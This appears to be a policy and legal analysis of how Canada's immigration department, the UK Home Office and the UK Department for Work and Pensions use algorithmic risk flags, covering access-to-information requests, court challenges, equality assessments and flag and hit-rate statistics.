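The best argument for internal review is that IRCC's staff already understand the indicators. The officer who added "Meridian" could quickly explain which firm prompted it, whereas an outside auditor would have to work that out. IRCC can also open any file without negotiating access and delete a bad indicator the same day.

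The department also has methods for this work. IRCC's 2018 *Internal audit of program integrity* describes how risk indicators come from quality checks and anti-fraud exercises, some of which measure how common a type of fraud is. It also describes "baselining", in which staff record how a programme is performing and check later for changes. For Chinook, this would mean checking a sample of applications that name Meridian before adding the keyword, and again a few months later.

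An internal review can also produce unflattering results. IRCC's November 2020 employee survey on racism revealed distrust of management, systemic bias and a wide gap between racialized and white employees' perceptions of discrimination. The government described these results in its reply to the committee and said IRCC would make the findings of a follow-up public.

Chinook is harder for the department to investigate. IRCC has told Parliament that the tool does not make reviews less thorough or change how officers decide. Evidence that a flag makes refusal more likely would contradict that position and could help applicants challenging refusals in court. An honest internal reviewer might still report it, but outsiders would have good reason to doubt a favourable result unless they could see the data and the method. Internal review is usually faster, but here the first formal step, a questionnaire,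 is more than two years late.

An outside auditor would have less at stake than an internal reviewer, and a favourable finding would carry more weight with applicants and judges. An auditor can read a confidential list of indicators without publishing it, so secrecy need not prevent an audit. The Office of the Auditor General, which reports to Parliament, has already audited IRCC's processing of permanent residence applications, as Tao's thesis records. But an audit every few years would be too slow to catch an indicator that caused harm within a month.

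It would make sense for IRCC to monitor its indicators continuously and for an outside auditor to choose and test a sample of that work. Under the government's plan, there would be no further review after a low score on the questionnaire, even if nobody had examined a flagged application.

Some of the department's critics have begun monitoring it themselves. Canadian Lawyer's *Lack of clarity on how immigration officials use automated tools* describes an organisation set up by immigration lawyers, including Tao and Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed. The two had learned first of Chinook, then of a triage tool and then of ITAT, and have since extended their inquiries to facial recognition and generative AI. Their group is independent of IRCC but, unlike an auditor, has no right to see the department's files.

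## Access requests and court challenges over the Canadian flags

The two legal ways for outsiders such as these lawyers to learn about flags are to request records under the federal Access to Information Act and to challenge a client's refusal in the Federal Court. These methods have produced useful information about Chinook, but they have not yet shown how often its indicators flag applicants, or that a flag led to a particular refusal.

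### The keywords and section 16(1)(b)

The Act covers records under a department's control, so a requester could ask IRCC for Chinook's training manuals, emails about who approves indicators, or the list of keywords. IRCC must release what it has unless an exemption applies. If an exemption covers only part of a document, IRCC must release the rest where it can reasonably separate the two. Citizens, permanent residents and anyone else present in Canada can use the Act. Nadia, who is abroad, would need someone in Canada to make the request.

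IRCC withholds the keywords under section 16(1)(b), which exempts information relating to "investigative techniques or plans for specific lawful investigations". The concern is that applicants who knew the words would avoid them. The department has to show that the keywords belong to the exempt category, but it does not have to prove that releasing them would cause harm. The neighbouring exemption, for information that could damage law enforcement, does require that proof. Because section 16(1)(b) is optional, the department must also consider releasing the keywords even if they qualify.

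The exemption probably covers "Meridian". The Act defines investigations to include those that pertain to the administration of a federal law, and an officer who lists a suspected forger's company is choosing whom to check. The exemption fits less well with a word such as "wedding", which marks an application for faster handling. It fits a count of flags least well, since a monthly total without the words would tell a forger very little.

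A requester who disagrees with IRCC can complain to the Information Commissioner, who can read the withheld list and order its release. The requester can then go to the Federal Court. The commissioner and the court would decide whether the exemption applies, not whether "Meridian" is a fair indicator. According to openparliament.ca, Jenny Kwan, a member of Parliament, asked officials to give the immigration committee the word flags so that members could check them for racist stereotypes. The Act's exemptions apply to access requests and do not limit a committee's power to call for documents.

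### Requesting a count that nobody has compiled

IRCC's position is that it has no record of flag statistics, which is different from claiming an exemption to withhold a record it holds. Under section 4(3) of the Act, a record that does not exist is treated as under a department's control if the department can produce it from a machine-readable record using its normal hardware, software and technical expertise. Under the regulations, however, the department need not produce the record if doing so would unreasonably interfere with its operations.

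"Not tracked" is therefore an incomplete answer. A researcher could ask for each visa office's monthly counts for 2025 of visitor visa applications decided, applications with an entry other than "N/A" in the indicator field, and refusals with and without such an entry. GCMS holds the office, date and decision, and IRCC has already given Parliament counts of decisions and refusals by country. If staff can query the indicator field in the same way, adding it to such a count should be routine, and IRCC would have a weak case for denying the request.

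The researcher's case is weaker if the entries are in free-text notes. Officers may write "N/A" for many reasons, and IRCC could argue that someone would have to read each file to find out which reason applied. Section 4(3) covers what a department can produce from its data by computer and does not oblige staff to do research by hand. A narrower request, such as one for the number of files from one office containing the exact phrase "Chinook 3+", might survive this objection. According to a legal article on Mondaq, the notes usually mention Chinook when an officer has used it.

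Even a successful request would leave gaps. A count based on GCMS would miss any flag that an officer forgot to copy there. A breakdown by keyword would again be open to refusal under section 16(1)(b), unless IRCC replaced each word with a code. Figures for small offices might be low enough to identify people. The word "unreasonably" also favours the department in practice, because a requester who has never seen how GCMS stores its fields can hardly dispute an estimate of the work involved.

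### One file and many files

Nadia can get her own file more easily. Since 2022, people outside Canada have been able to request their personal information under the federal Privacy Act. Her full notes should show whether the officer used Chinook and whether an indicator matched. IRCC may black out the indicator word, but a blacked-out entry would still suggest a match if other applicants' files show "N/A" in the same place.

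Lawyers could learn more by pooling their clients' files. If 40 employees of Meridian Textiles had applied through different law firms and every file had an entry in the indicator field, the lawyers could guess the common cause. They could also compare the files of applicants of different nationalities within one visa office.

However, people mostly ask for their notes after a refusal, so the notes they obtain are not a representative sample of all applications. For example, if an office flagged 1,000 of 10,000 applicants, then refused 60% of those flagged and 30% of the others, it would refuse 3,300 people, of whom 600 had a flag. Flags would appear in 18% of the refused files, although the office flagged only 10% of its applicants. Finding out whether flagged applicants were refused more often would also require the files of successful applicants. Lawyers have some of those, but clients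 who can afford a lawyer may differ from other applicants.

### The government's test case

In judicial review, the Federal Court decides whether the procedure was fair and whether the officer's decision was reasonable, using the approach the Supreme Court set out in *Vavilov* (2019). To assess reasonableness, the judge reads the officer's reasons against the evidence and the law. The court does not decide who deserves a visa, so if the reasons don't justify the decision, a different officer decides the application again. The department supplies the case file, known as the certified tribunal record.

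In *Ocran v Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2022), the government was the first to ask for a ruling on whether a tribunal record is deficient because IRCC does not keep Chinook's spreadsheets. Abigail Ocran had not raised this issue, and she objected to the affidavit that the government filed in support. Justice Little declined to rule because the two sides had no dispute about the record and the government had given no legal basis for an advisory opinion. Christian (2022), in *Canada Study Permit Litigation*, describes Ocran's as a test case in which IRCC sought judicial approval for Chinook that "never came".

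Ocran lost on the ordinary grounds. The judge saw no contradiction in the officer's treatment of her uncle, and read "third party" to mean only that someone else would pay for her studies. He agreed that the officer had wrongly held her lack of travel against her, but did not think this error important enough to overturn the refusal.

### Attacking the tool or the reasons

Four decisions in 2023 had sharply different results, depending on what the applicant challenged. In *Haghshenas v Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023), an Iranian man had been refused a work permit to start an elevator business. He argued that artificial intelligence had produced the refusal through Chinook, IRCC's spreadsheet tool, and that no such decision could be reasonable until IRCC explained how machine learning had replaced human input. Justice Brown accepted that artificial intelligence had "assembled"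 some of the input, although IRCC does not describe Chinook that way. But he found that the use of AI was irrelevant because an officer had made the decision, and wrote that holding otherwise would "elevate process over substance".

That reasoning works if the process doesn't affect the substance of the decision, but a flag may affect it. Nadia's officer read her bank statements more warily because of "Meridian", and his doubts about her savings became the substance of the refusal. Tao disputes the phrase from *Haghshenas*, arguing in a thesis that failing to understand the process weakens a court's review of both fairness and reasonableness.

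In *Raja v Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023), a restaurant owner from Iran who planned to open a restaurant in Ontario argued that Chinook gathers information and generates notes so quickly that his application could not have been properly assessed. Justice Ahmed left open the possibility that an applicant might prove such unfairness, but Raja had no evidence connecting the tool to any defect in his own case. The judge also did not find it unfair that Raja received the officer's notes only after requesting them under Rule 9 of the court's immigration rules. In *Haghshenas*, the court had likewise put the burden on applicants to request the working file.

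A few days later, Farshid Safarian won his case, *Safarian v Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023). The notes on his study permit consisted largely of stock sentences that, in the words of Justice Grammond, "appear to be generated by the Chinook software". The judge's objection was that the reasons were "devoid of logic", not that they used stock sentences. The officer had doubted Safarian's plan to take an MBA because his first degree was in another field, he had held the same job for seven years, and his employer had promised a promotion without mentioning a raise.

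At the hearing, the government's lawyer suggested another explanation for the refusal: the employer's letter described the duties of Safarian's current job almost word for word, so perhaps the MBA would change nothing. The judge would not let the government justify the decision with a reason missing from the notes. By the same principle, the government should not be able to defend a badly reasoned refusal by revealing in court that the applicant had been flagged. The rule does not help an applicant if the notes omit the flag and are otherwise coherent.

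Justice Grammond decided *Khosravi v Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023) five days after *Safarian*. Kimia Khosravi had left engineering for tourism and wanted to study hotel management before building a resort on family land in northern Iran. The officer called the course redundant. It seemed to the judge from the notes that the officer had picked out a few facts, ticked the matching boxes and missed the gist of the application. He did not know whether Chinook was responsible, but he set the refusal aside and warned that a decision may well be unreasonable if a tool gives the officer a "truncated vision" of the application.

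Safarian and Khosravi won without having to prove anything about the software, but their cases revealed nothing about it, and neither judgment discusses a risk indicator.

### *Mehrara* and the missing material

The question the government had raised in *Ocran* came up again in October 2024, this time in a real dispute. Fatemah Mehrara wanted to take a management degree in Canada and bring her son, but an officer refused them both. They argued that Chinook had limited the officer's independent judgement and that the tribunal record was incomplete without the tool's working notes, risk indicators and spreadsheet. They also asked the court to stop presuming, in every Chinook case, that the officer had considered all the evidence.

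The usual way to obtain missing documents is a motion under Rule 17, which requires the department to produce all relevant documents in its possession or control. The applicants had not brought one because they believed that nothing was left to produce. The Federal Court said Rule 17 was still the right route, but decided the point as if they had brought the motion. Justice Battista added that if a motion yields nothing, the judge should consider the missing information when deciding whether the refusal is justified. He quoted an appeal judge's warning that withholding what an official relied on raises "the spectre of immunization" from review.

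A document's relevance depends on what the application for review is really about. This one was about a mismatch between Mehrara's evidence and the officer's reasons, which the judge could see without any material from Chinook. He then dealt with the three items separately.

Justice Battista excluded the working notes because a court reviews an officer's final reasons. He thought judicial review would become unworkable if judges had to examine every thought the officer had before deciding. That argument is less convincing for a note about a flag.

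The risk indicators were irrelevant because none had matched. As evidence of this, the judge relied on both the "N/A" in the file and the officer's testimony that she did not know what the indicators were. The "N/A" is much better evidence, because an officer can react to a mark on the screen without knowing what the department calls it or where it came from.

The judge found that everything in the spreadsheet was also in GCMS, apart from the working notes he had already ruled out. He found no evidence for the applicants' suspicion that the spreadsheet also generated statistics. Their expert, Tao, whose affidavit and exhibits ran to 1,105 pages, said he did not know whether Chinook still showed historical trends to the deciding officer in November 2023. The judge concluded that no concern arose, so Tao's lack of knowledge counted against the applicants even though the government was the party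 that could have known.

Mehrara still won, because the officer had not explained why her detailed study plan was illogical, or why leaving her husband in Iran gave her too little reason to return. The court sent both applications to another officer. It kept the presumption that officers consider all the evidence, but said it should not be hard to overcome if the officer's reasons leave out something important.

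The judge warned about deletion in paragraph 69, the last of the judgment. He wrote that the record was complete in this case but might not be in others, "particularly in applications where risk indicators are present", so IRCC's systematic daily deletion "may not reflect best practice". He did not order IRCC to keep anything. An appeal would normally have required him to certify a question of general importance, and neither he nor the judges in the five earlier cases certified one.

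### The demand for clear evidence

Judges have continued to reject later applicants' general attacks on Chinook. In *Espinosa Cotacachi* (2024), a woman pointed out that an officer had refused her and her relatives very quickly and for nearly identical reasons. According to a law firm's account on Mondaq, the court replied that the relatives had relied on the same documents, so different reasons would have been more troubling. The court also called her theory about Chinook speculation and said it lacked "clear evidence".

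The phrase reappeared in *Pjetracaj* (2025), where a man who had been refused a visitor visa argued that the officer had delegated the decision to Chinook. He also argued that using the tool displaced the presumption that the officer had considered his evidence. There was no proof that the officer had used Chinook. The court held that its use "does not, in itself and without clear evidence, raise an issue" of reasonableness or fairness. The law firm suggested that a new standard of proof might be emerging, and that applicants might hire IT experts to meet it. The judgment can also be read more narrowly, as a restatement of *Raja*. Under either reading, an expert could do little, because the spreadsheet no longer exists.

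In *Dhaliwal v Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2025), Manmohan Singh Dhaliwal argued that Chinook had denied him his right to be heard, since the refusal of his work permit contained no analysis of his evidence. Justice Grant answered that a failure to consider evidence concerns reasonableness more than fairness, whatever technology the officer used. The distinction matters because judges defer to officers on reasonableness but not on fairness. Dhaliwal's case was also weak on the facts, because he had sent the officer no evidence of his family ties in India.

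Two overviews from July 2026 report no ruling that changes this position. Karas and Asadi conclude that an applicant must connect the tool to a concrete error, such as overlooked evidence. *AI and accountability* (Karas, 2026) adds that the information needed to do so is often unavailable.

### Proving that a flag mattered

For Nadia, this requirement is circular. She must show that the material about "Meridian" is relevant to her case before she can obtain it, but to do so she needs to know that the software flagged her and that the flag influenced the officer. IRCC withholds the keywords, the officer's sheet was gone within a day, and the reasons she received mention only her savings.

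She also generally has only 60 days after learning of the refusal to apply to the court, and *Mehrara* shows that the original application largely determines which documents are relevant later. Her lawyer would do well to request her full notes at once, mention any flag in the application, and bring a Rule 17 motion even if IRCC says it has nothing, so that the judge would have to address the question *Mehrara* left open.

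Such a case could also draw on the principle, restated in *Ocran*, that an officer who considers facts or issues extraneous to an application must tell the applicant and let her respond. The suspicion attached to "Meridian" came from a stranger's payslips, which were clearly extraneous to Nadia's application. IRCC would answer that the officer never saw the payslips and refused Nadia because of her own bank statements. A single file could hardly settle the matter, because even with the flag in evidence, the judge would not know whether the officer would have found the same savings adequate without it. Comparing flagged and unflagged applicants with similar savings would help, but IRCC has not compiled the necessary figures.

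The court avoids this difficulty by reviewing the reasons on their own. According to *Mehrara*, it can establish whether an officer considered the relevant evidence by checking whether the reasons analyse it. Applicants therefore do not have to prove how the software works, and the approach produced the right result for people who were refused for reasons that made no sense. It helps Nadia much less, because an officer can coherently explain doubts about thin savings. Even if she won, the next officer might see the same mark beside her application, because a court order to reconsider one refusal does not remove a keyword from the list.

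The legal scholar Paul Daly draws a broader lesson from *Mehrara* in *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on the blog Administrative Law Matters. He reads the case to mean that officials need not tell the court more about a tool unless their reasons indicate that they used it in a way that calls the decision into question. He knew of no Canadian case that had met this test, and he links the test to the general rule that protects officials' internal deliberations. Judicial review is therefore a poor way to learn how government uses technology, and he suggests that critics focus on access requests and changes to the law.

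Daly is right about the forum, at least for flags. Access requests are more promising for totals than for keywords, and a well-drafted request under section 4(3) would force IRCC to say whether it cannot count its flags or has chosen not to. Changing the law could achieve more. Tao proposes adding procedural protections to the Immigration and Refugee Protection Act, together with a procedural code. If these required IRCC to keep a record of every match and to disclose in its reasons that one had occurred, Nadia would learn of the flag along with her refusal, even if IRCC kept the keyword secret.

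## British immigration flags: when disclosure is refused to prevent evasion

Canada's immigration department can withhold its keywords without proving that their release would cause harm, but the Home Office, which runs the UK's immigration system, must show under the Freedom of Information Act 2000 that disclosure would be likely to prejudice immigration controls or the prevention or detection of crime. It must then show that the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure. In disputes over two of its tools, the Home Office has therefore had to explain how people might use knowledge of a flag to avoid it.

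### How the marriage tool sorts couples

In a sham marriage, the couple has no genuine relationship and at least one partner marries to get round immigration controls. Registrars must refer a planned marriage to the Home Office if either partner is a foreign national with limited or no immigration status, or cannot prove an exemption. Since at least April 2019 an algorithm has rated these couples red or green, according to Public Law Project's *Sham marriages and algorithmic decision making in the Home Office* (2021), an early account by a legal charity.

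A couple flagged green can marry after the usual notice period. If a couple is flagged red, the Home Office extends the period and investigates, which delays the wedding even if it finds nothing wrong. Partners who fail to cooperate without a reasonable excuse are unlikely to get permission to marry, according to the Upper Tribunal's decision in *Public Law Project v Information Commissioner* (2024).

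According to Legal Action Group's *Automated decision making risks to fairness*, the tool was a random forest classifier, a machine-learning method that combines the results of many decision trees, each built from past cases. The Home Office trained it on the outcomes of earlier sham-marriage cases and chose eight criteria, of which it has disclosed three: unusual behaviour noticed by the registrar, the number of journeys the couple have made together, and the age gap between them.

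### What the equality assessment showed

British public bodies use equality impact assessments to consider how a policy affects different groups. The assessment for the marriage tool included a graph of how often couples failed triage, by the nationality of either partner. The labelled figures below are approximate and come from evidence summarised in the First-tier Tribunal's *Public Law Project v The Information Commissioner* (2023).

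| Nationality of one partner | Couples rated red | Marriages triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Bulgarian, Greek | 20–25% | Under 500 |
| Albanian, Romanian | 20–25% | Over 1,250 |
| Pakistani | 15% | Over 1,250 |
| Indian | 10% | Over 1,250 |

These figures are flag rates, which Canada has not produced for Chinook. Albanian couples were flagged at between 2 and 2.5 times the rate of Indian couples. The Home Office wrote that nationality was not an input, and that the graph was only "a record of those nationalities involved", not evidence of indirect discrimination.

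Reuben Binns, a computer scientist who gave evidence for the Public Law Project, disagreed. He argued that an algorithm that disadvantages people with a protected characteristic discriminates indirectly unless there is an objective justification, and he knew of none from the Home Office. He also explained how a disparity between nationalities could arise without nationality as an input. The model could have learned bias from past investigations, a risk it shares with Canada's data-mining tool. A large age gap between spouses might also predict sham marriages in most of the population but be normal in genuine marriages within a small community.

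The graph doesn't show hit rates by nationality. openDemocracy obtained some overall figures through an access request and published them in *Thousands of couples face 'humiliating' Home Office sham marriage checks*. Between 2016 and 2022, registrars referred 107,432 cases, and the Home Office investigated about 15,000 and found 1,319 sham marriages. If all of those came from the investigated cases, the hit rate was about 9%. But the period includes several years before the algorithm was introduced, so the figure doesn't measure how well the algorithm worked.

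### The request for the criteria

In November 2020 the Public Law Project asked the Home Office for the equality assessment and the internal guidance. The Home Office sent the assessment with the criteria blacked out. It later disclosed one criterion, the age gap, because this was the only one that touched on a protected characteristic and it thought the public should be able to understand any resulting indirect discrimination. The Information Commissioner, who regulates access to information and data protection, upheld the refusal to release the rest. The Public Law Project appealed to the First-tier Tribunal, seeking the five remaining criteria but not their weights.

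Both witnesses gave evidence for the charity. Binns said that a list of inputs was enough to look for direct discrimination and for proxies, such as attendance at a single-sex school, which can indicate gender. Joe Tomlinson, a professor of public law, argued that nobody can manipulate a fixed trait and that officials should assess the risk for each criterion separately. The evidence of harm was mainly the Commissioner's account of the Home Office's reasoning, some of which was confidential. The tribunal also read the five criteria in a closed bundle that the charity could not see.

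Tomlinson, one of the witnesses, could not say whether any of the secret criteria were fixed traits, because he did not know what they were. When the case reached the Upper Tribunal, the judge said that not knowing the criteria was one reason the professors had not directly addressed the likely effect of disclosure.

The First-tier Tribunal dismissed the appeal in February 2023. It considered it "predictable" that people who understood the criteria would adapt their behaviour or answers. It accepted that there would be "some indirect discrimination", but gave more weight to the "very strong" public interest in enforcing the law. It added that people could challenge discrimination through judicial review and use data protection law to ask about automated decisions. It also noted that the outcome for a couple depends on the investigation, not the triage.

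That last point leaves out the delay that a red rating itself causes. The tribunal also doubted that the criteria would help anyone understand the bias, because registrars' referrals could be biased too, but that is a reason to examine both stages. The Upper Tribunal later agreed that the first panel should have dealt with the immigration and crime exemptions from data protection rights, although it thought the omission had made no difference to the result.

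The charity also sought the data behind the graph, but lost on procedural grounds. The First-tier Tribunal treated this as a new request because the original had asked for "assessments". The Upper Tribunal disagreed with that reasoning, but found that there was no decision to appeal because the Commissioner had forgotten to rule on the point. Anyone seeking flag counts from a British public body would be wise to ask for the underlying data in their first request.

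In February 2024, more than three years after the request, the Upper Tribunal dismissed the further appeal on every ground. Its task was to look for legal errors, so it found only that the first panel's prediction was not irrational, without deciding whether the prediction was right.

By then the Public Law Project, though still losing the argument about criteria, had used the flag rates in the graph it already had as the basis for a challenge. Two weeks after losing in 2023, it sent the Home Office a formal letter threatening judicial review for nationality discrimination, as described in its *Legal action launched over sham marriage screening algorithm*. According to Legal Action Group, the correspondence revealed that the tool now used six criteria and that officials had been reviewing every red case since at least the end of 2021. The Home Office then withdrew the tool and has since replaced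 it with a different algorithm, according to Privacy International's *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025), so the charity would have to start again with the replacement.

### A tool that recommends enforcement

The Home Office cited the marriage case when it defended the secrecy of a second system, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC). IPIC, which was piloted in 2016, searches the records of people who may be liable to removal from the UK and suggests what officials might do next. It applies rules that staff have written and does not learn from past cases.

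Privacy International, a campaign group, pieced together how IPIC works from redacted manuals and other official documents. Its inputs include nationality, immigration history, markers of poor health or vulnerability, criminal record, associations with other people and data from electronic tags. Some of its sets of rules help staff prepare removals or trace people who have absconded, while others identify people who could report to the authorities digitally. The Home Office has told inspectors that interventions can include detaining people when they report in person, but it has blacked out many other actions in the manuals.

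Officials can also filter some recommendations by age or nationality. The equality assessment for IPIC mentions using filters to find people for charter flights. If the Home Office books a flight to one country, the flag rate for that country's nationals may rise that month even if nothing about them has changed. An auditor would therefore need the filter settings as well as the flag counts. Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK* (2025) warns that filtering by nationality may amount to direct discrimination.

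The Home Office says that IPIC only helps staff choose which case to work on and does not recommend whether to grant an application or bail. Privacy International accepts that this may be strictly true, but argues that a suggestion that someone is suitable for detention can lead directly to their detention.

### What a year of requests produced

Privacy International sent the Home Office seven questions in October 2023. It received a heavily redacted data protection assessment and some short answers, but no training materials. After the group complained, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) had to issue a formal notice to get the department to respond. In October 2024 the Home Office released the full list of input data and redacted versions of the manuals.

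The ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), issued the following month, allowed the remaining redactions. The Home Office had argued that people who knew how it ranked cases could make their own cases a low priority, and that details of the filters could expose operations it had not announced. Privacy International replied that knowing what a tool recommends does not reveal how it reaches the recommendation, and that a person would need to know the weights and control the inputs to exploit it. The ICO preferred the Home Office's view, partly because of confidential examples that it could not repeat.

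The ICO also accepted that IPIC involves no profiling, although according to Privacy International, the Home Office's own data protection assessment says it does. On accuracy, the department said only that it checks a random sample of data from its rules every year, and it gave no results.

None of the seven questions was about how many recommendations IPIC makes or how often officials accept them. The manuals suggest that the Home Office could easily provide these figures. Managers can generate reports on all activity under a set of rules over up to six months. A search by a person's reference number shows what IPIC recommended, whether an official accepted it, and when. The Home Office keeps each recommendation for at least five years. IPIC has something close to a central log, which Chinook lacks.

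### Reasons for rejecting but not for accepting

Privacy International found in the Home Office's manuals that an official who rejects an IPIC recommendation must give a reason, while one who accepts it need not. For removals, the official picks a reason from a menu and can add an explanation. According to the manual, this helps to identify problems in the rules or the data.

The official also has only five days to change an acceptance but 20 days to change a rejection. Privacy International calls these features "design nudges" towards acceptance. The Home Office may have had an innocent reason for the shorter period, since enforcement cannot begin while an acceptance can still be changed. But a wrong acceptance could lead to someone's detention, so officials should have at least as long to reconsider it. The Home Office told the ICO that it sets no targets for acceptances or rejections and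 encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations. Staff must also enter an accepted action in another system before anything happens, which gives them another chance to notice a mistake.

The difference means that the record contains more information about rejections than acceptances. If one official spends half an hour checking a person's file before accepting the recommendation, and another clicks "accept" after a few seconds, the two entries look the same unless IPIC also records how they used it. The reasons for rejection reveal only the errors that somebody noticed. An acceptance rate of 95% could mean that the rules are excellent or that hardly anyone is checking the recommendations.

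The risk is real because Home Office records contain mistakes. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* refers to thousands of cases in which the department listed people with the wrong name, photograph or immigration status. Requiring a reason for every acceptance might only produce stock phrases, as in some Canadian refusals. Blind reviews of randomly chosen acceptances, like those the Canadian committee wanted for immigration applications, would probably be more useful.

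### The complaint and its result so far

Privacy International took these concerns to the ICO in August 2025, this time under data protection law. It alleges that the Home Office tells people too little about IPIC, lacks a clear legal basis for it and may allow decisions without meaningful human involvement. It estimates that the department has probably used IPIC and a second tool on tens of thousands of people, and it asks the ICO to order the Home Office to stop processing data with either tool.

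The second tool calculates a "harm score" and recommends whether someone on immigration bail should keep wearing a GPS ankle tag. The Home Office says it stopped using this tool in August 2023, but in a May 2024 letter it mentioned an automated recommendation in an individual case. These statements contradict each other, which shows that an official answer to an access request may be wrong.

Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reported that the ICO was investigating the complaint. Privacy International's case summary, *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* (2025), gives no outcome. The ICO has since reprimanded the Home Office over Helios rather than IPIC. Biometric Update's *ICO reprimands UK Home Office over border watchlist errors* describes Helios as a border watchlist system whose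 users had no effective way to report inaccurate data.

The ICO has limited capacity for such work. It received nearly 40,000 complaints in 2025 and now ranks them by likely harm, according to Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026). But it is well placed to examine IPIC, because it has already read the redacted passages. Its 2024 decision was about whether to make them public, which need not prevent the ICO from using them to check whether the tool is lawful.

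### The case for secrecy

The evasion argument is strongest when a criminal group arranges many marriages for money. If such a group knew that shared journeys counted in a couple's favour, it could book flights for couples who have never met. It could also coach them before they saw the registrar. Tomlinson's point about fixed traits hardly applies here, because a client cannot change her age but the organiser can pair her with a man closer to it. The Home Office also tells each couple whether it will be investigated, so the group could try different combinations and see which ones pass.

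The Upper Tribunal relied on much of this reasoning. It did not require examples of past evasion, because the question was what people would probably do in future. That is fair up to a point, since successful evasion is hard to see, but the Home Office could look for signs of it. Three of the marriage criteria are public, so the department could check whether referred couples reported more shared journeys after the criteria were released, and whether shared journeys became a less reliable sign of a genuine relationship. The tribunals had no such evidence.

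Cofone and Strandburg (2019) give the fullest reply in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, which the Public Law Project's witness quoted. They accept that gaming is possible but consider it much rarer than officials suggest. The risk depends on how closely a criterion tracks what officials want to know, how easily people can change it, and whether the change leads to a wrong decision. A couple with a genuine relationship who learn that travel matters might produce evidence of a trip missing from official records, which would change the result by correcting an error. Cofone and Strandburg add that officials can either keep a weak criterion secret or invest in one that is harder to manipulate.

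The Upper Tribunal answered that the professors had concentrated on people changing their behaviour and paid less attention to lying and organised crime. This is a good answer for marriages but less convincing for IPIC, where many inputs, such as past detention or nationality, are outside a person's control. The Home Office feared that people would make "spurious claims" to lower their priority. But its published guidance already tells staff to check that a person has no pending asylum or human rights claim before removing them, so keeping that barrier to removal secret in IPIC would protect very little.

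### Which disclosures would help someone evade

The risk varies greatly with what the Home Office releases:

| Disclosure | Use to someone evading | Use to an overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Full source code with the trained model or rules | High: an organiser could test invented couples until one passed | Allows a replay |
| List of criteria | Moderate: shows what to change, but not by how much | Reveals possible proxies for nationality |
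| Weights and thresholds | High if the criteria are known | Shows which criteria drive a disparity |
| Flag rates by nationality | Low, though they might influence the choice of partner | Reveal unequal treatment worth investigating |
| Hit rates and error rates | Low: they show the odds of detection, but not how to improve them | Show how often suspicion is justified |

The source code used to train a random forest may be standard software that reveals nothing about marriages. The risk comes from disclosing the trained model, which contains the criteria and cut-off points. With rules like IPIC's, however, the code and the criteria may be almost the same thing.

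Even totals can be sensitive if they are recent and detailed. A sudden rise in removal recommendations for one nationality could warn people of a charter flight. Publishing annual figures several months later would avoid this, and the Home Office could combine very small groups. It has already released flag rates by nationality for the marriage tool and overall results for marriage referrals. Neither tribunal had to decide whether such totals would help people evade the rules, and the arguments they heard about criteria do not easily extend to totals. For IPIC, the Home Office could publish last year's recommendations, acceptances and rejections for each broad type of work without revealing any filters.

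## British benefit-fraud flags: internal fairness checks and the national auditor

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs Britain's welfare and pension payments, uses a machine-learning model to flag possible fraud. For years it was as reluctant as the Home Office to release details, but in July 2025 it published comparisons of flag rates and hit rates between groups of claimants. That is more than the public has for Chinook or IPIC. The department did this review itself, so the review's value depends heavily on how the department measured accuracy and what it did about bad results.

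### How the model handles a request

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for people of working age with low or no earnings. The first payment can take up to six weeks, and claimants who cannot wait that long can ask the Department for Work and Pensions for an advance, a loan that it recovers from later payments. The department paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion in the year to March 2025, according to *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), its fairness assessment of that model.

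Claimants once had to attend an interview before receiving an advance. After requests moved online, the National Audit Office (NAO), which audits government spending for Parliament, reported about 100,000 suspected fraudulent claims in 18 months, worth between £98 million and £147 million. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) describes the model, which went live in May 2022, as one of several controls that followed.

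The model learns from the outcomes of past requests and estimates the probability that each new one is fraudulent. Suppose Graham, who is 58, loses his job and asks for an advance, and the model rates his request as high risk. The Department for Work and Pensions holds the payment until an employee has examined the evidence and approved or refused the request. The employee does not see the score or know that the model sent the case. If the employee refuses, Graham can ask again, and the department decides separately whether he is entitled to Universal Credit. He can also appeal, although *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the department's entry for the model in a national register, states that there is no distinct process for cases involving the model.

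### What the random sample measures

The department also sends employees a random selection of requests that the model rated low risk. Employees cannot tell these requests from the others, so they have less reason to suspect Graham. Nadia's visa officer, however, saw a mark beside her application.

Mixing the cases also lets the department check whether the model does better than chance. In 2024-25, employees refused high-risk requests 2.9 times as often as requests in a random sample that contained both kinds. The department says this sample combined high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". This presumably means that it included the same fraction of all high-risk requests as of all low-risk requests, which would make it resemble all the requests that the model scored. If half the sample were high-risk, the ratio could not exceed 2 without further weighting, even if employees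 refused no low-risk requests.

The assessment gives neither the hit rate nor the number of flags, so readers cannot work out from the ratio how many people the model flagged wrongly. If employees refuse 1% of the random sample, the hit rate is 2.9%, and about 97 of every 100 flags are mistaken. If they refuse 20%, the hit rate is 58%. The department has told Parliament that employees refused about 7,000 flagged requests over three years. At a constant hit rate of 2.9%, that would mean about 240,000 flags, and at 58%, about 12,000.

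The department also counts every refusal of a flagged request as a correct flag. If Graham could not produce a document in time and the employee refused him, his case would count as a success for the model. This is less of a problem than it would be for visas, because the employee does not know about the flag, so it cannot cause the refusal. But a refusal is still weaker evidence than a full investigation. Sir Peter Schofield, the department's most senior official, told members of Parliament that it has no "formal random enquiry programme" to measure how many requests are fraudulent, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026). The department's estimate of fraud on advances in 2024-25 ranges from zero to £60 million.

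### Disparities between groups

The July 2025 assessment divides each group's flag rate by that of a comparison group, then does the same with hit rates:

| Group | Comparison group | Ratio of flag rates | Ratio of hit rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
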